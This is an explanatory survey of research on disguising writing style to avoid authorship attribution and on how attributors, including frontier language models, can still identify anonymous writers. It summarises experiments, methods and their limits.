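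The writers mainly simplified their prose. They used shorter sentences and words, and many told the researchers that they were "dumbing down" their writing. Small changes can be enough to make a simple attribution method give the wrong author. Kacmarcik and Gamon calculated in 2006 that about 14 changes per thousand words would shift the attribution of the disputed Federalist papers from Madison to Hamilton, although they changed only the measured word rates, not the essays themselves.

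Part of the drop in accuracy came from a change of subject. Brennan and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on the writing that people had submitted, where one person's pieces often shared a subject. The new passages were on set topics, so accuracy would have fallen even if nobody had tried to hide. *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022) repeated the test with new writers and a control group. It randomly assigned people to describe their neighbourhood normally (21 people), while hiding their style (27) or while imitating McCarthy (17).

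With ten candidates, the attributor named the right person about 40% of the time in the control group and about 20% when people disguised their writing, compared with 10% for guessing. An hour's work by an amateur removed much of the evidence of authorship in a short text, but not all of it. These figures are rough because the groups were small. All the attributors had trained only on ordinary writing.

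### Translation there and back

The simplest automatic method is to translate a text into another language and back. Brennan and colleagues tried German, Japanese, and German followed by Japanese. One round trip generally lowered the accuracy of two attributors from about 65% to about 50%, and that of the synonym-based attributor from about 85% to about 75%. The translations also damaged the text. After translation through German and Japanese, a line from *The Road*, "Just remember that the things you put into your head are there forever", began "You are dead, that there always is set".

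The 2022 replication tested neural translation software, which is better than the earlier kind. Translating text into Japanese and back reduced the attributor's accuracy by about as much as imitating McCarthy did, and it seldom changed the meaning drastically. But some short sentences came back word for word, and the misspelling "optomistic" was still there after translation into German and back. A misspelling like this could identify someone who makes it regularly. A whistleblower would also need translation software that runs offline, because an employer that monitors its network could see text sent to a translation website.

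Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, compared round-trip translation with five neural style-transfer systems, including the cross-aligned autoencoder of Shen and colleagues. They tested whether a classifier could still predict the author's race or gender, an easier task than naming the author. On tweets labelled by race, the classifier's F1 score (from 0 to 100, lower when it mislabels or misses more texts) fell from 88.8 on the originals to 66.7 after translation into Chinese and back. Translating through Chinese changed "thank u papi" to "Thank you dad", while translating through French kept "papi".

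The style-transfer systems reduced the score much further, to between 14.0 and 44.3, but lost more of the content. On a separate set of reviews, human raters gave the Chinese round trip 4.19 out of 5 for keeping the content, and two of the style-transfer systems 3.42 and 2.89.

The lowest scores are also less impressive than they look. With only two groups, a classifier that scores 14 is nearly always wrong, so reversing its answers would usually reveal the group, as with the style adversary of John and colleagues.

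### Training against a classifier

Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2017), in *A4NT*, trained a network specifically to defeat the classifiers that reveal an author's age, gender or identity. To hide a teenager's age, the network rewrites the teenager's blog in the style of an adult. An encoder reads each sentence, and separate decoders write the teenage and adult versions. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

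L = w₁L_style + w₂L_meaning + w₃L_language

The style loss is the negative log of the probability that a classifier assigns to the target group, here adults. The training is adversarial because the classifier learns at the same time to distinguish real adult sentences from rewritten ones. The language loss is lower when a language model trained on adult writing assigns the sentence a higher probability, which discourages broken grammar.

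To calculate the meaning loss, the program passes the rewrite to the network that works in the other direction and finds the probability that this network would output the original sentence. The loss is the same sum of −log probabilities as an autoencoder's reconstruction loss, so it rises sharply if the rewrite has lost a word of the original. As with back-translation, this can favour rewrites that keep traces of the author's wording.

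Shetty and colleagues tested the network on posts by 19,320 bloggers. A separately trained classifier had an F1 score of 0.88, on a scale of 0 to 1, when it classified the original blogs as written by teenagers or adults. Every version of the network lowered the score to less than the 0.54 expected from guessing. The version with the lowest score, 0.08, measured meaning with sentence embeddings instead of the reverse network, and its output no longer resembled the input. The version with the reverse network kept more of the meaning.

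The identity test covered only two people, Barack Obama and Donald Trump, using 372 speeches. The classifier told the two apart perfectly before rewriting and did worse than guessing afterwards. However, all the systems lost much of the speeches' meaning, and even a simple autoencoder trained on the other man's speeches fooled the classifier. This is weak evidence of how well rewriting would hide a private person among many candidates, most of whom have not left tens of thousands of sentences to train on.

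### Searching for words that fool the attributor

Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues (2019), in *A Girl Has No Name*, replaced the training with a search. Their program, Mutant-X, needs no training on the author's earlier writing, but it has to be able to query an attributor that can already recognise the author. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the document, replacing words with others of similar meaning.
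2. It gives each copy to the attributor. A copy gets a higher score if the attributor gives the true author a lower probability and if the meaning stays close to the original.
3. It combines parts of different copies, makes further replacements and repeats the process until the attributor names someone else.

Mahmood and colleagues tested Mutant-X against several attributors on two collections of text. It cut their accuracy by 37% on average, with a range of 12% to 64%, compared with 14% for three leading systems from the PAN obfuscation competition. They measured how well the rewrites kept the original meaning with METEOR, which scores the overlap between two texts from 0 to 1 and counts synonyms as matches. Mutant-X averaged 0.51 and the competing systems 0.38.

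These results assume that the author can query the same attributor that the investigator will use. When Mahmood and colleagues changed the attributor, Mutant-X did much worse. *Avengers Ensemble! Improving Transferability of Authorship Obfuscation* (2021) describes a way to search for changes using several classifiers at once, so that the changes are less specific to any one classifier.

Gröndahl and Asokan (2019), in *Effective writing style transfer via combinatorial paraphrasing*, argue that in realistic cases the author knows neither the investigator's type of classifier nor its training data, and so has to practise on a substitute classifier. Their program, ParChoice, generates many paraphrases by rule and uses the substitute to choose among them. It can turn "John saw Mary" into "Mary was seen by John", replace "restriction" with "constraint", drop a comma or add a typing error. Because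 the rules limit what can change, ParChoice kept more of the meaning than Mutant-X did. Using both programs in succession hid the authors in Brennan and colleagues' two collections better than either did alone.

Gröndahl and Asokan also tested three neural encoder-decoder systems and found that the systems kept the meaning only when they copied the sentence exactly. An investigator with the same software could defeat all three systems, and ParChoice too, by training the attributor on rewritten texts. ParChoice resisted this only when it chose its paraphrases at random. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation* (2022), attributors trained on rewritten texts came within 5% to 10% of their accuracy on ordinary texts. The evasion rates reported for A4NT and Mutant-X therefore apply only to attributors that have not been trained on rewritten texts.

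### Who gets the blame instead

Mahmood and colleagues count a rewrite as a success if the attributor picks any candidate other than the true author. In a closed set, every such success attributes the text to someone who didn't write it, so a fair test has to count the people wrongly named, as well as measure how often the rewrites evade attribution and how much of the meaning they keep.

Suppose an employer has ten suspects, and Alice has written 100 anonymous texts. The attributor names her as the author of 70 before rewriting and 20 afterwards. If the other 80 are spread evenly among her nine colleagues, each gets about nine, and Alice is still the leading suspect. If the rewriting moves every text towards a style that happens to resemble that of her colleague Ben, he might get 60, and the employer would probably accuse him. The evasion rate is 80% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether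 the rewriting protects Alice or harms Ben.

In Brennan and colleagues' experiment, the attribution methods often assigned disguised passages to certain other writers when those writers were on the list of candidates. An investigator could reduce the harm from such errors by treating the top-ranked name as a lead rather than a finding.

### Noise with a guarantee

Each of these programs has a weakness against attributors that its designers did not anticipate. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard first developed for databases, limits what any attributor can learn, including those that nobody has built yet. It applies to programs that make random choices. For a rewriting program, the guarantee is that for any two possible originals x and x′ and any output y:

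P(y | x) ≤ e^ε × P(y | x′)

The privacy budget ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is 0, any given output is just as likely whatever the original said, so it reveals nothing about the author but also conveys none of the original's meaning. A useful rewrite needs a larger budget, which weakens the protection.

The exponential mechanism is a standard way to make a random choice that meets the guarantee. ER-AE, an early system for hiding authors in this way, used it to choose words as it regenerated a text. Each candidate word w gets a score u(w) between 0 and 1 for how well it fits the original, and the program chooses w with probability:

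P(w) = exp(ε u(w) / 2) / Σ exp(ε u(v) / 2)

The sum is over all candidate words v. Changing the original can multiply the top of the fraction by at most e^(ε/2) and divide the bottom by at most the same amount, so the probability changes by a factor of at most e^ε.

Suppose the only candidates are "upon" and "on". In a sentence by Hamilton, "upon" scores 1 and "on" scores 0. In a sentence by Madison, the scores are reversed.

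| Budget ε | Chance of "upon", Hamilton's sentence | Chance of "upon", Madison's sentence | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 148 |

When the budget is 1, an investigator who sees "upon" in the output can raise the odds that Hamilton wrote the original by a factor of only 1.65. But these factors multiply over a text, so if twenty such choices all came out as "upon", the odds would rise by a factor of about 22,000.

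A real program also has to choose from a whole vocabulary. Suppose one word fits perfectly and 10,000 others score 0. With a budget of 1, the program would choose the perfect word about once in 6,000 attempts, and with a budget of 10, about once in 70. To choose it 96% of the time, the program would need a budget of about 25, which allows a ratio of up to e^25, or about 72 billion to 1. The guarantee is then almost meaningless, so any protection has to come from how the rewriting changes the text in practice.

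Random word choices also do little to change sentence structure. If a program replaces the words of a sentence one at a time, the sentence keeps its length and the order of its clauses, and an attributor can measure both habits. Khan, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Am No One* that noise in individual words damages a text without removing all signs of its author, and that noise added to a sentence's internal vector leaves its grammar largely intact.

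### Rewriting with language models

More recent systems use language models to rewrite whole sentences, but offer no formal guarantee. *JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small model that an author can run without first training it on their own writing. It extracts keywords from the original, has the model write many new sentences that must contain them (constrained decoding), and then filters the results.

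The keywords preserve the subject of the text, but everything around them can change, including the meaning. For example, the system could keep the keywords "losses", "auditors" and "two years" from "The firm hid its losses from the auditors for two years" and write "For two years the auditors ignored the losses", which blames the wrong people. The system depends on its filter to catch such errors.

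Other systems change features of style directly. ALISON ranks the phrases that most reveal the author and replaces them. StyleRemix separately adjusts named elements of style, so a user can see what it changed.

In September 2026, Khan and colleagues published a system in which a language model reads five samples of an author's writing and describes the author's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation. The model then rewrites the text to remove those habits and keep the content. The system does not query any attributor, so its changes are not fitted to one.

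They tested it on blog posts by ten people and on Google reviews by nine. An attributor trained on each group's original texts predicted who wrote the rewritten ones. In the table, similarity measures how close the rewrite's meaning is to the original's, and the original scores 1. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a language model, so lower is more fluent.

| Rewriting method | Blogs: attributor's F1 | Blogs: similarity | Blogs: perplexity | Reviews: attributor's F1 | Reviews: similarity |
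|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5 | 1 | 41 | 76.8 | 1 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 25 | 7.1 | 0.59 | 8,770 | 23.4 | 0.59 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 250 | 60.6 | 0.83 | 905 | 64.9 | 0.91 |
| ALISON | 29.5 | 0.70 | 368 | 29.7 | 0.61 |
| Plain paraphrase | 36.6 | 0.75 | 56 | 29.4 | 0.79 |
| Neutral style, no description | 24.1 | 0.69 | 42 | 22.6 | 0.75 |
| Khan and colleagues, Llama model | 26.0 | 0.70 | 42 | 20.8 | 0.71 |
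| Khan and colleagues, MiniCPM model | 49.5 | 0.82 | 62 | 47.9 | 0.89 |

The differentially private method either made the blog posts almost unreadable or left them nearly as easy to attribute as before. Even the almost unreadable version had a similarity score of 0.59, so a score of 0.70 does not show that a rewrite has kept the meaning well. In Khan and colleagues' example, "an interesting article on human stupidity" became "an intriguing piece about human behavior patterns".

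The description of the author's style added little protection. Asking the same Llama model for a neutral style, without the description, worked slightly better on the blogs and slightly worse on the reviews. The choice of model mattered much more. With MiniCPM, the system kept more of the original wording, and the attributor's score was about twice as high as with Llama. The methods that hid authors best tended to change the content most. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the attributor's score does not distinguish hidden style from lost content, so some of the apparent protection may come from removing what people wrote about.

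Khan and colleagues also retrained the attributor on rewritten reviews. Its score rose from 21 to 35, still well below the 77 on the original reviews. Guessing among the nine people would score about 11. The attributors were modified versions of BERT and a related model, both far smaller than the frontier models of late 2026, so the test does not show how well the system would work against the strongest attributors.

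### Authors who publish many texts

Most tests measure one text at a time, but a pseudonymous forum account may hold hundreds. In an earlier experiment by Bao and Carpuat on unmodified Reddit comments, an attributor placed the true author among its top eight candidates 2% of the time when given one comment and 93% of the time when given 16. Rewriting each comment separately may not hide the author, because an attributor that combines the comments can detect a faint habit that survives in all of them.

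Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, choose the rewrites of an account's texts together. A first model reduces each text to a more general summary, and a language model writes several new versions from it. The program discards the half whose style vectors are closest to the original. It then divides the account's texts into two collections and chooses versions that make the collections look like the work of different people. For each candidate version c, it calculates:

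L(c) = α × partner(c) − (1 − α) × crowd(c)

The partner term is the cosine similarity between the collection containing c and the account's other collection. The crowd term is the first collection's average similarity to the most similar collections by other users. A lower L is better. If α is 0.5, a version with a partner similarity of 0.80 and a crowd similarity of 0.60 scores 0.10, while one with 0.70 and 0.66 scores 0.02, so the program chooses the second. Among versions with nearly equal scores, it chooses the one that shares the fewest runs of characters with the account's other collection.

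Ma and colleagues tested the system in August 2026 on 250 Reddit users who had posted about financial hardship and on 250 bloggers. They compared it with JAMDEC and with Bao and Carpuat's KiP, which trains a language model to balance privacy, meaning and fluency. The attributors compared two collections of 16 rewritten texts from each account. The table gives AUC on a scale of 0 to 100, where guessing scores 50.

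| Test with 16 texts per collection | KiP | JAMDEC | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, mean reciprocal rank (LUAR) | 92.7 | 54.7 | 39.8 |
| Reddit, AUC for verification | 92.6 | 81.4 | 64.1 |
| Reddit, AUC with an older stylometric method | 84.2 | 90.1 | 71.6 |
| Blogs, true author in top eight (LUAR) | 94.0% | 83.6% | 61.4% |
| Blogs, AUC for verification | 85.3 | 73.3 | 68.6 |

With one text in each collection, the new system reduced LUAR on Reddit to about the level of guessing. With 16 texts in each, LUAR still put the right blogger in the top eight 61.4% of the time, compared with 3.2% for guessing. Choosing the versions together therefore slows the build-up of evidence but does not stop it. The right-hand column slightly overstates the system's performance, because it gives the better result from two versions of the system that use different language models, and neither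 was best in every test.

The program uses a LUAR-based network to choose its rewrites, so the tests with LUAR are not independent. The program kept its advantage over JAMDEC and KiP with the other attributors, but Ma and colleagues did not train any attributor on its output. They recommend that future work test stronger adaptive attributors.

In these tests both collections had been rewritten, as they would be for a pseudonymous author who puts every post through the program. But a journalist may have signed articles online in their original form. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested whether an attributor with original articles by 500 journalists could match them to the journalists' rewritten tweets. The correct journalist was among the attributor's top eight candidates 5% to 6% of the time with the better version of the new system, 7% to 8% with JAMDEC and 13% to 15% with KiP. Random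 guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. With all three systems, some of the protection may come from the shortness of the original tweets.

The rewritten texts are also less faithful than a careful paraphrase. According to an automatic classifier, between 14.5% and 17% of the rewritten Reddit posts no longer had the same sentiment as the originals. The posts can still mention revealing events, such as an illness, because the system is meant to keep those details.

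The crowd term rewards versions that resemble other users' writing, so it makes misattribution more likely by design. Ma and colleagues warn that the program may lead an attributor to link an account to an innocent user, especially in a small community. They recommend monitoring whether the false matches fall mostly on particular people.

### Ordinary AI polishing

Many people now change their style by asking a chatbot to improve a draft, without meaning to hide who they are. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish each one, with neutral requests such as improving the clarity or grammar. The content changed little, and 87% of the rewrites scored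 above 0.95 for similarity to the original.

Polishing made the texts more alike in style. Across the study's datasets and models, it reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21% to 50%. Variance is an average of squared differences, so the typical distance from the average shrank by 11% to 29%. Sourati and colleagues also found that the variance of published Reddit stories, local news articles and research abstracts fell in the years after ChatGPT's release. As more writing takes on this common style, a polished anonymous text will attract less suspicion.

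Sourati and colleagues did not test whether an attributor could still identify the writers, and a smaller spread between writers does not by itself make anyone anonymous. If two people average 16 and 24 words per sentence, and polishing halves the variance between them without changing their combined average, they would then average about 17 and 23. An attributor that had only seen their unpolished writing might confuse them. But an investigator who polished both suspects' samples with the same chatbot could still tell them apart if each person's average sentence length varied little from one polished text to the next.

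## Can a text be traced after its style has been changed?

A text can often be traced after its style has been changed. Rewriting software leaves its own marks, attribution models can train on rewritten texts, and the content that a rewrite keeps may reveal the writer. Content became the most serious weakness of style changes as a way to hide in 2026, when the strongest language models could name many writers from a single text without a list of suspects.

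### Marks that the software leaves

Software that replaces words often picks ones that fit badly. In an example from *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, the search program Mutant-X turned "What was the first print run?" into "What was the ane print run?" A language model gives a word like "ane" a low probability, so an unusual number of improbable words suggests that a program has altered the text.

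Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2020), in *A Girl Has A Name*, built detectors on this idea. They used BERT or GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each word in a document from its context. In one version, they sorted the probabilities from highest to lowest, plotted them as a curve and passed the image to a network already trained to recognise images. The curve tends to fall more steeply for a rewritten document, and a classifier learned to tell rewritten documents from originals.

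Researchers rewrote academic texts and blog posts with Mutant-X and two rule-based programs, then trained detectors to recognise the rewrites, using documents by five authors for training and documents by five others for testing. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.92 on the academic texts and 0.77 on the blog posts. When the test included only rewrites that had fooled a program that identifies authors, the best scores rose to 0.95 and 0.83, so with these programs, the rewrites that hid their authors were easier to detect.

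The scores are somewhat inflated, because Mahmood and colleagues tried 160 detectors and reported the ones that did best on the test documents. Half of the 160 had an average score of about 0.72 or less. The detectors also did poorly on some programs. On the academic texts, their average error rate was 72% for Mutant-X, compared with 7% for a program that simplifies sentences by rule.

Rewrites made up about one in eight of the blog posts in the test, but they are probably rarer in most real collections. The best detector caught 71% of the rewrites, and 85% of the posts it flagged were rewrites, so it also flagged about 1.8% of the genuine posts. If only one post in 100 were a rewrite, then among 10,000 posts it would flag 71 rewrites and about 180 genuine posts. About seven in ten of the posts it flagged would then be genuine.

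In Khan and colleagues' test, blog posts that a language model had rewritten in a neutral style were about as probable as the originals, so improbable words do not reveal a chatbot's rewrite. But chatbots have a recognisable style. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, asked language models to judge separately who had supplied a document's ideas and who had written its prose. Their sample of 860 documents included texts in which a model had rewritten or polished a person's work. Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model they tested, recognised the prose of these texts as AI-written 81% of the time and the ideas as human 99% of the time. It did not mistake any fully human text for AI prose. The 81% may understate its ability to recognise a thorough rewrite, because some of the edits were very light.

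An investigator can recognise many AI rewrites, but AI prose is now so common that this reveals little about the writer's motive. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI text, labelled 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated. Recognising a rewrite is more useful for deciding when to use an authorship attribution method suited to rewritten text.

### Training on rewritten text

An adaptive attributor has been trained or adjusted for rewritten texts. An investigator who suspects that the author used a certain program can run every suspect's known writing through it and train the attributor on the results. The 2022 study that gave the "print run" example tried this on 15 bloggers, with 80 posts by each for training and another 20 for testing. Its attributor measured several hundred features of style and combined the votes of 50 decision trees.

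The two rewriting programs were Mutant-X and DS-PAN. DS-PAN follows rules such as expanding contractions, replacing words with synonyms and deleting remarks in brackets. The table gives the percentage of posts that the attributor assigned to the right blogger. Guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| Attributor's training texts | Original posts | DS-PAN rewrites | Mutant-X rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
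| Original posts | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN rewrites | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X rewrites | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Both kinds of rewrite | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Both kinds and original posts | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

Mutant-X cut the attributor's accuracy from 76.7% to 44.3%, but training the attributor on Mutant-X rewrites raised it to 75.7%. Against DS-PAN, retraining recovered about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. Retraining presumably works because a program changes all of a blogger's texts in similar ways, so the attributor can learn what each blogger's habits look like after rewriting.

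Training on rewrites from the wrong program is less useful. Training on DS-PAN rewrites raised accuracy on Mutant-X rewrites from 44.3% to 57.3%, but training on Mutant-X rewrites slightly lowered accuracy on DS-PAN rewrites. An investigator who doesn't know which program the author used can train on the output of several. This lowered accuracy on ordinary posts by about ten points but recovered much of the lost accuracy on both kinds of rewrite.

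The experiment covered only 15 possible authors, and the two programs mostly change individual words. Language models change whole sentences, and retraining has recovered less of the loss against them. In Khan and colleagues' test on reviews, it recovered only about a quarter.

An investigator may be able to work out which company's chatbot to imitate. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had written from instructions, though it seldom named the exact model. A model's rewrite of a person's text may be harder to trace, because it keeps some of the writer's choices.

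### Naming a writer from one text

A program that identifies writers by comparing styles needs samples of the suspects' writing. Desai and colleagues tested whether language models could name a writer without such samples. They gave each model one text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, tools or list of candidates, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training.

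To make sure that the models hadn't memorised who wrote each text, Desai and colleagues used peer reviews whose authors had never been publicly identified, and texts that appeared online after the release of Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. The largest collection was 15,136 reviews by 3,342 reviewers for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the researchers, who had been the conference's programme co-chair, ran the tests on these reviews himself and did not share the reviews with his co-authors.

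The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person.

| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 |
| Private reviews by six volunteers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 |
| Public journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Research papers on language processing | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 |
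| Short stories and novel excerpts | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 |
| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 |

An answer counted as correct if it named any co-author of a paper or gave the username of a Reddit commenter, which may not reveal the person's real name. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model tested with public weights, identified 5.4% of the ICML reviewers.

The ICML score counts a name as correct even if the first name is abbreviated or the middle name is missing. Requiring exact matches would reduce Fable's score from 55.5% to 50.2%. ICML reviewers are also unusually easy to identify because they tend to publish research under their own names, so the score is weak evidence of how well Fable could identify someone who rarely writes in public.

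An investigator often has a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues repeated the test on 2,000 of the reviews and gave Fable the 3,672 names on the conference's public list of reviewers. Its accuracy rose from 55.4% to 76.1%. The highest possible score was 84.1%, because some reviewers had kept their names off the list.

### Who is easiest to name

On Reddit, Fable's accuracy depended heavily on how much the person had posted in the same forum over the previous year:

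| Posts and comments in the forum | Comments tested | Named by Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% |

The 2.1% is a single comment. Active users also wrote more of the test comments, so the overall score of 31% overstates the risk to a typical user. When every user was counted equally, Fable's average accuracy was 24%. Stories showed a similar pattern. Fable correctly named the writer for 4% of stories by writers with no profile on the book-rating site Goodreads, and for all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings there.

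A likely explanation is that the models had seen more of these people's writing in training. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so Desai and colleagues asked each model to rate its familiarity with a given name or username from 0 to 3, without showing it a text. Fable named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and 76% of those it rated 3. For Reddit accounts, Opus's familiarity rating separated the users it could name from the rest with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the number of recent posts.

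More computation helps a model identify writers who are slightly familiar to it. Desai and colleagues tested Fable on 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, varying its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. On accounts that Fable rated a little familiar, its accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest setting to 38% at the highest. There were only 19 such accounts, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Accuracy stayed near 90% for very familiar accounts and rose only from 0% to 8% for unfamiliar ones. So a model that fails to name a writer at its normal setting may succeed at a higher one.

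### When to believe the answer

The models had to give a name even when they were unsure, so most of the names were wrong. On the public texts, Fable was right 27% of the time. Its stated confidence helps to identify the correct answers. It was right 87% of the time when it reported a confidence of 25% or more, which it did for a quarter of the texts, and about 7% of the time otherwise.

A well-calibrated model is right 30% of the time when its confidence is 30%. Fable was underconfident, with an average confidence of 17.5% on these texts. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. DeepSeek was overconfident, with an average confidence of 43% and an accuracy of 5%.

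Good calibration makes the method more dangerous to anonymity, because an investigator can run it on thousands of texts and keep only the confident answers. A single answer still isn't proof, because about one in seven of the answers in which Fable reported at least 25% confidence was wrong, and each wrong name could lead to a false accusation.

### Subject matter or style?

The models usually cited both content and style when explaining their answers. For one signed review in a Nature journal, Fable cited the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", a specialist point about economic growth, and British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. A model's explanation may not describe how it reached the name, so experiments that change the input are better evidence.

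Citations are the clearest clue in the content. Among the public reviews, 106 cited the reviewer's own work. Fable named the reviewer in 80% of these and in 17% of the others.

Desai and colleagues also measured how far a paper's topic alone gives its authors away. They took 34 recent papers that Pangram labelled as human-written and gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of each:

| What Opus 5.5 received | Papers for which it named an author |
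|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full main text | 76% |

Given the keywords or the abstract, Opus was asked to name two researchers who work on the problem, and its answer counted as correct if either was a co-author. Accuracy rose from 12% to 53%, so a short description of the research reveals a lot about who wrote it. Changing the style doesn't remove this clue, because the rewritten paper must still describe the same research.

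The further rise to 76% cannot be attributed to style alone, because the full text also includes details of the experiments and citations of the authors' earlier work. With only 34 papers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 88% for the full text and from about 37% to 69% for the abstract. The experiment shows that subject matter can be enough to identify an author, but it does not measure how much style adds.

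### Paraphrasing against frontier models

To test paraphrasing as a defence, Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon write two paraphrases of each text, meant to make the author's style harder to recognise without changing the meaning. Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors. The table gives their accuracy averaged over the two paraphrases, and a range covers the results of both models.

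| Texts | Attributor | Original | Paraphrase | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private reviews | Both | 40.7–41.2% | 14.9–15.6% | about 63% |
| Public reviews | Both | 20.8–23.5% | 14.8–15.2% | about a third |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | Argon | 10.0% | 6.9% | 31% |
| Stories | Argon | 18.6% | 15.8% | 15% |
| Papers | Opus 5.5 | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

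Paraphrasing helped private reviewers most, but all 398 of those reviews came from six people, so other reviewers might see a smaller benefit. It barely protected the authors of stories and papers. A paraphrased paper still describes the same research, and a paraphrased story keeps its plot and characters. Well-known writers could usually still be identified. Of 34 stories by authors Opus rated very familiar, it named the right author for 32 before the paraphrase and for an average of 27.5 afterwards.

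The test could understate or overstate how well paraphrasing hides a writer. One model wrote all the paraphrases from one prompt, and a more thorough rewrite might hide people better. The attributors had no special preparation for paraphrased text, and one that adapted to it might recover some of the lost accuracy. Fable 5.2, which named almost twice as many Reddit users as Opus on the original comments, was not one of the attributors.

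### Rewriting with the attributor's help

Instead of paraphrasing the whole text, an author could change the features that an attributor relies on. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests this on news articles. Its agent, a language model that can use other software, calculates figures such as average sentence length, the number of different words and the amount of punctuation. The model then uses these figures to judge how likely it is that two sets of writing have the same author.

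In the easier of the two tests, the investigator already has one suspect, who wrote half of the test articles. With 500 of the suspect's earlier articles, the agent had an F1 score of 0.827, compared with 0.681 when the model judged the writing without the figures. In the harder test, there is no suspect, and the agent chooses candidates from a database of journalists. It ranked the true author among its top three 15.6% of the time.

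For the defence, the agent lists the features that most reveal the author and turns them into instructions for a rewrite. Zhang and Zhang compared this guided rewrite with a plain paraphrase:

| Rewriting | One suspect, F1 score | No suspect, true author in top three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.827 | 15.6% |
| Plain paraphrase | 0.762 | 3.5% |
| Guided rewrite | 0.561 | 1.2% |

The plain paraphrase prevented more than three-quarters of the successful identifications when there was no suspect, but had little effect when there was one. Paraphrasing may therefore stop a stranger from finding a journalist among thousands of writers, but fail against an employer who already suspects someone and has hundreds of samples of that person's writing.

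The guided rewrite protected the author much better, bringing the score for a single suspect close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But in Khan and colleagues' system, a description of the author's style added little protection. A likely reason is that the same agent wrote Zhang and Zhang's instructions and judged the result, so the rewrite removed exactly what the agent measured, an advantage that a real author seldom has. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025 that is far behind those in Desai and colleagues' tests, and Zhang and Zhang did not retrain or adjust it for rewritten articles.

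### Linking people by facts

An investigator can ignore style almost entirely. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, matched online accounts mainly by what people said about themselves. One experiment linked profiles on LinkedIn, a professional network, to accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. It used 987 people who had publicly connected the two, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts. The matching had four steps:

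1. A language model summarised each forum user's posts as a short biography, and each LinkedIn profile as a list of jobs, schools and similar facts.
2. The program turned the summaries into vectors and found the 100 forum users closest to each LinkedIn profile, out of about 89,000.
3. A language model chose the most likely match or declined to choose.
4. A stronger model checked the chosen pair and reported its confidence.

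Lermen and colleagues measured precision, the share of proposed matches that are right, and recall, the share of true matches that the system finds. When they set the confidence threshold for 99% precision, recall was 45.1%. The system linked about 445 people correctly and four or five wrongly. An older method, which compared lists of attributes such as cities, employers and programming languages, found 0.1% of the matches at the same precision. Vector search without the two reasoning steps found 4.4%.

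The system can find the author even from summaries that discard most of the original wording, so paraphrasing a text but keeping its facts would probably do little to hide who wrote it.

More facts make a person easier to find. In another experiment, Lermen and colleagues reduced Reddit users' posts about films to a list of titles, estimated ratings and dates, then tried to match each user's activity in one forum with their activity in others. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Starting a new account may not help much. When the researchers split 5,000 users' comments into two periods a year apart, the system matched about a third of the users from a pool of 10,000 candidates at 99% precision.

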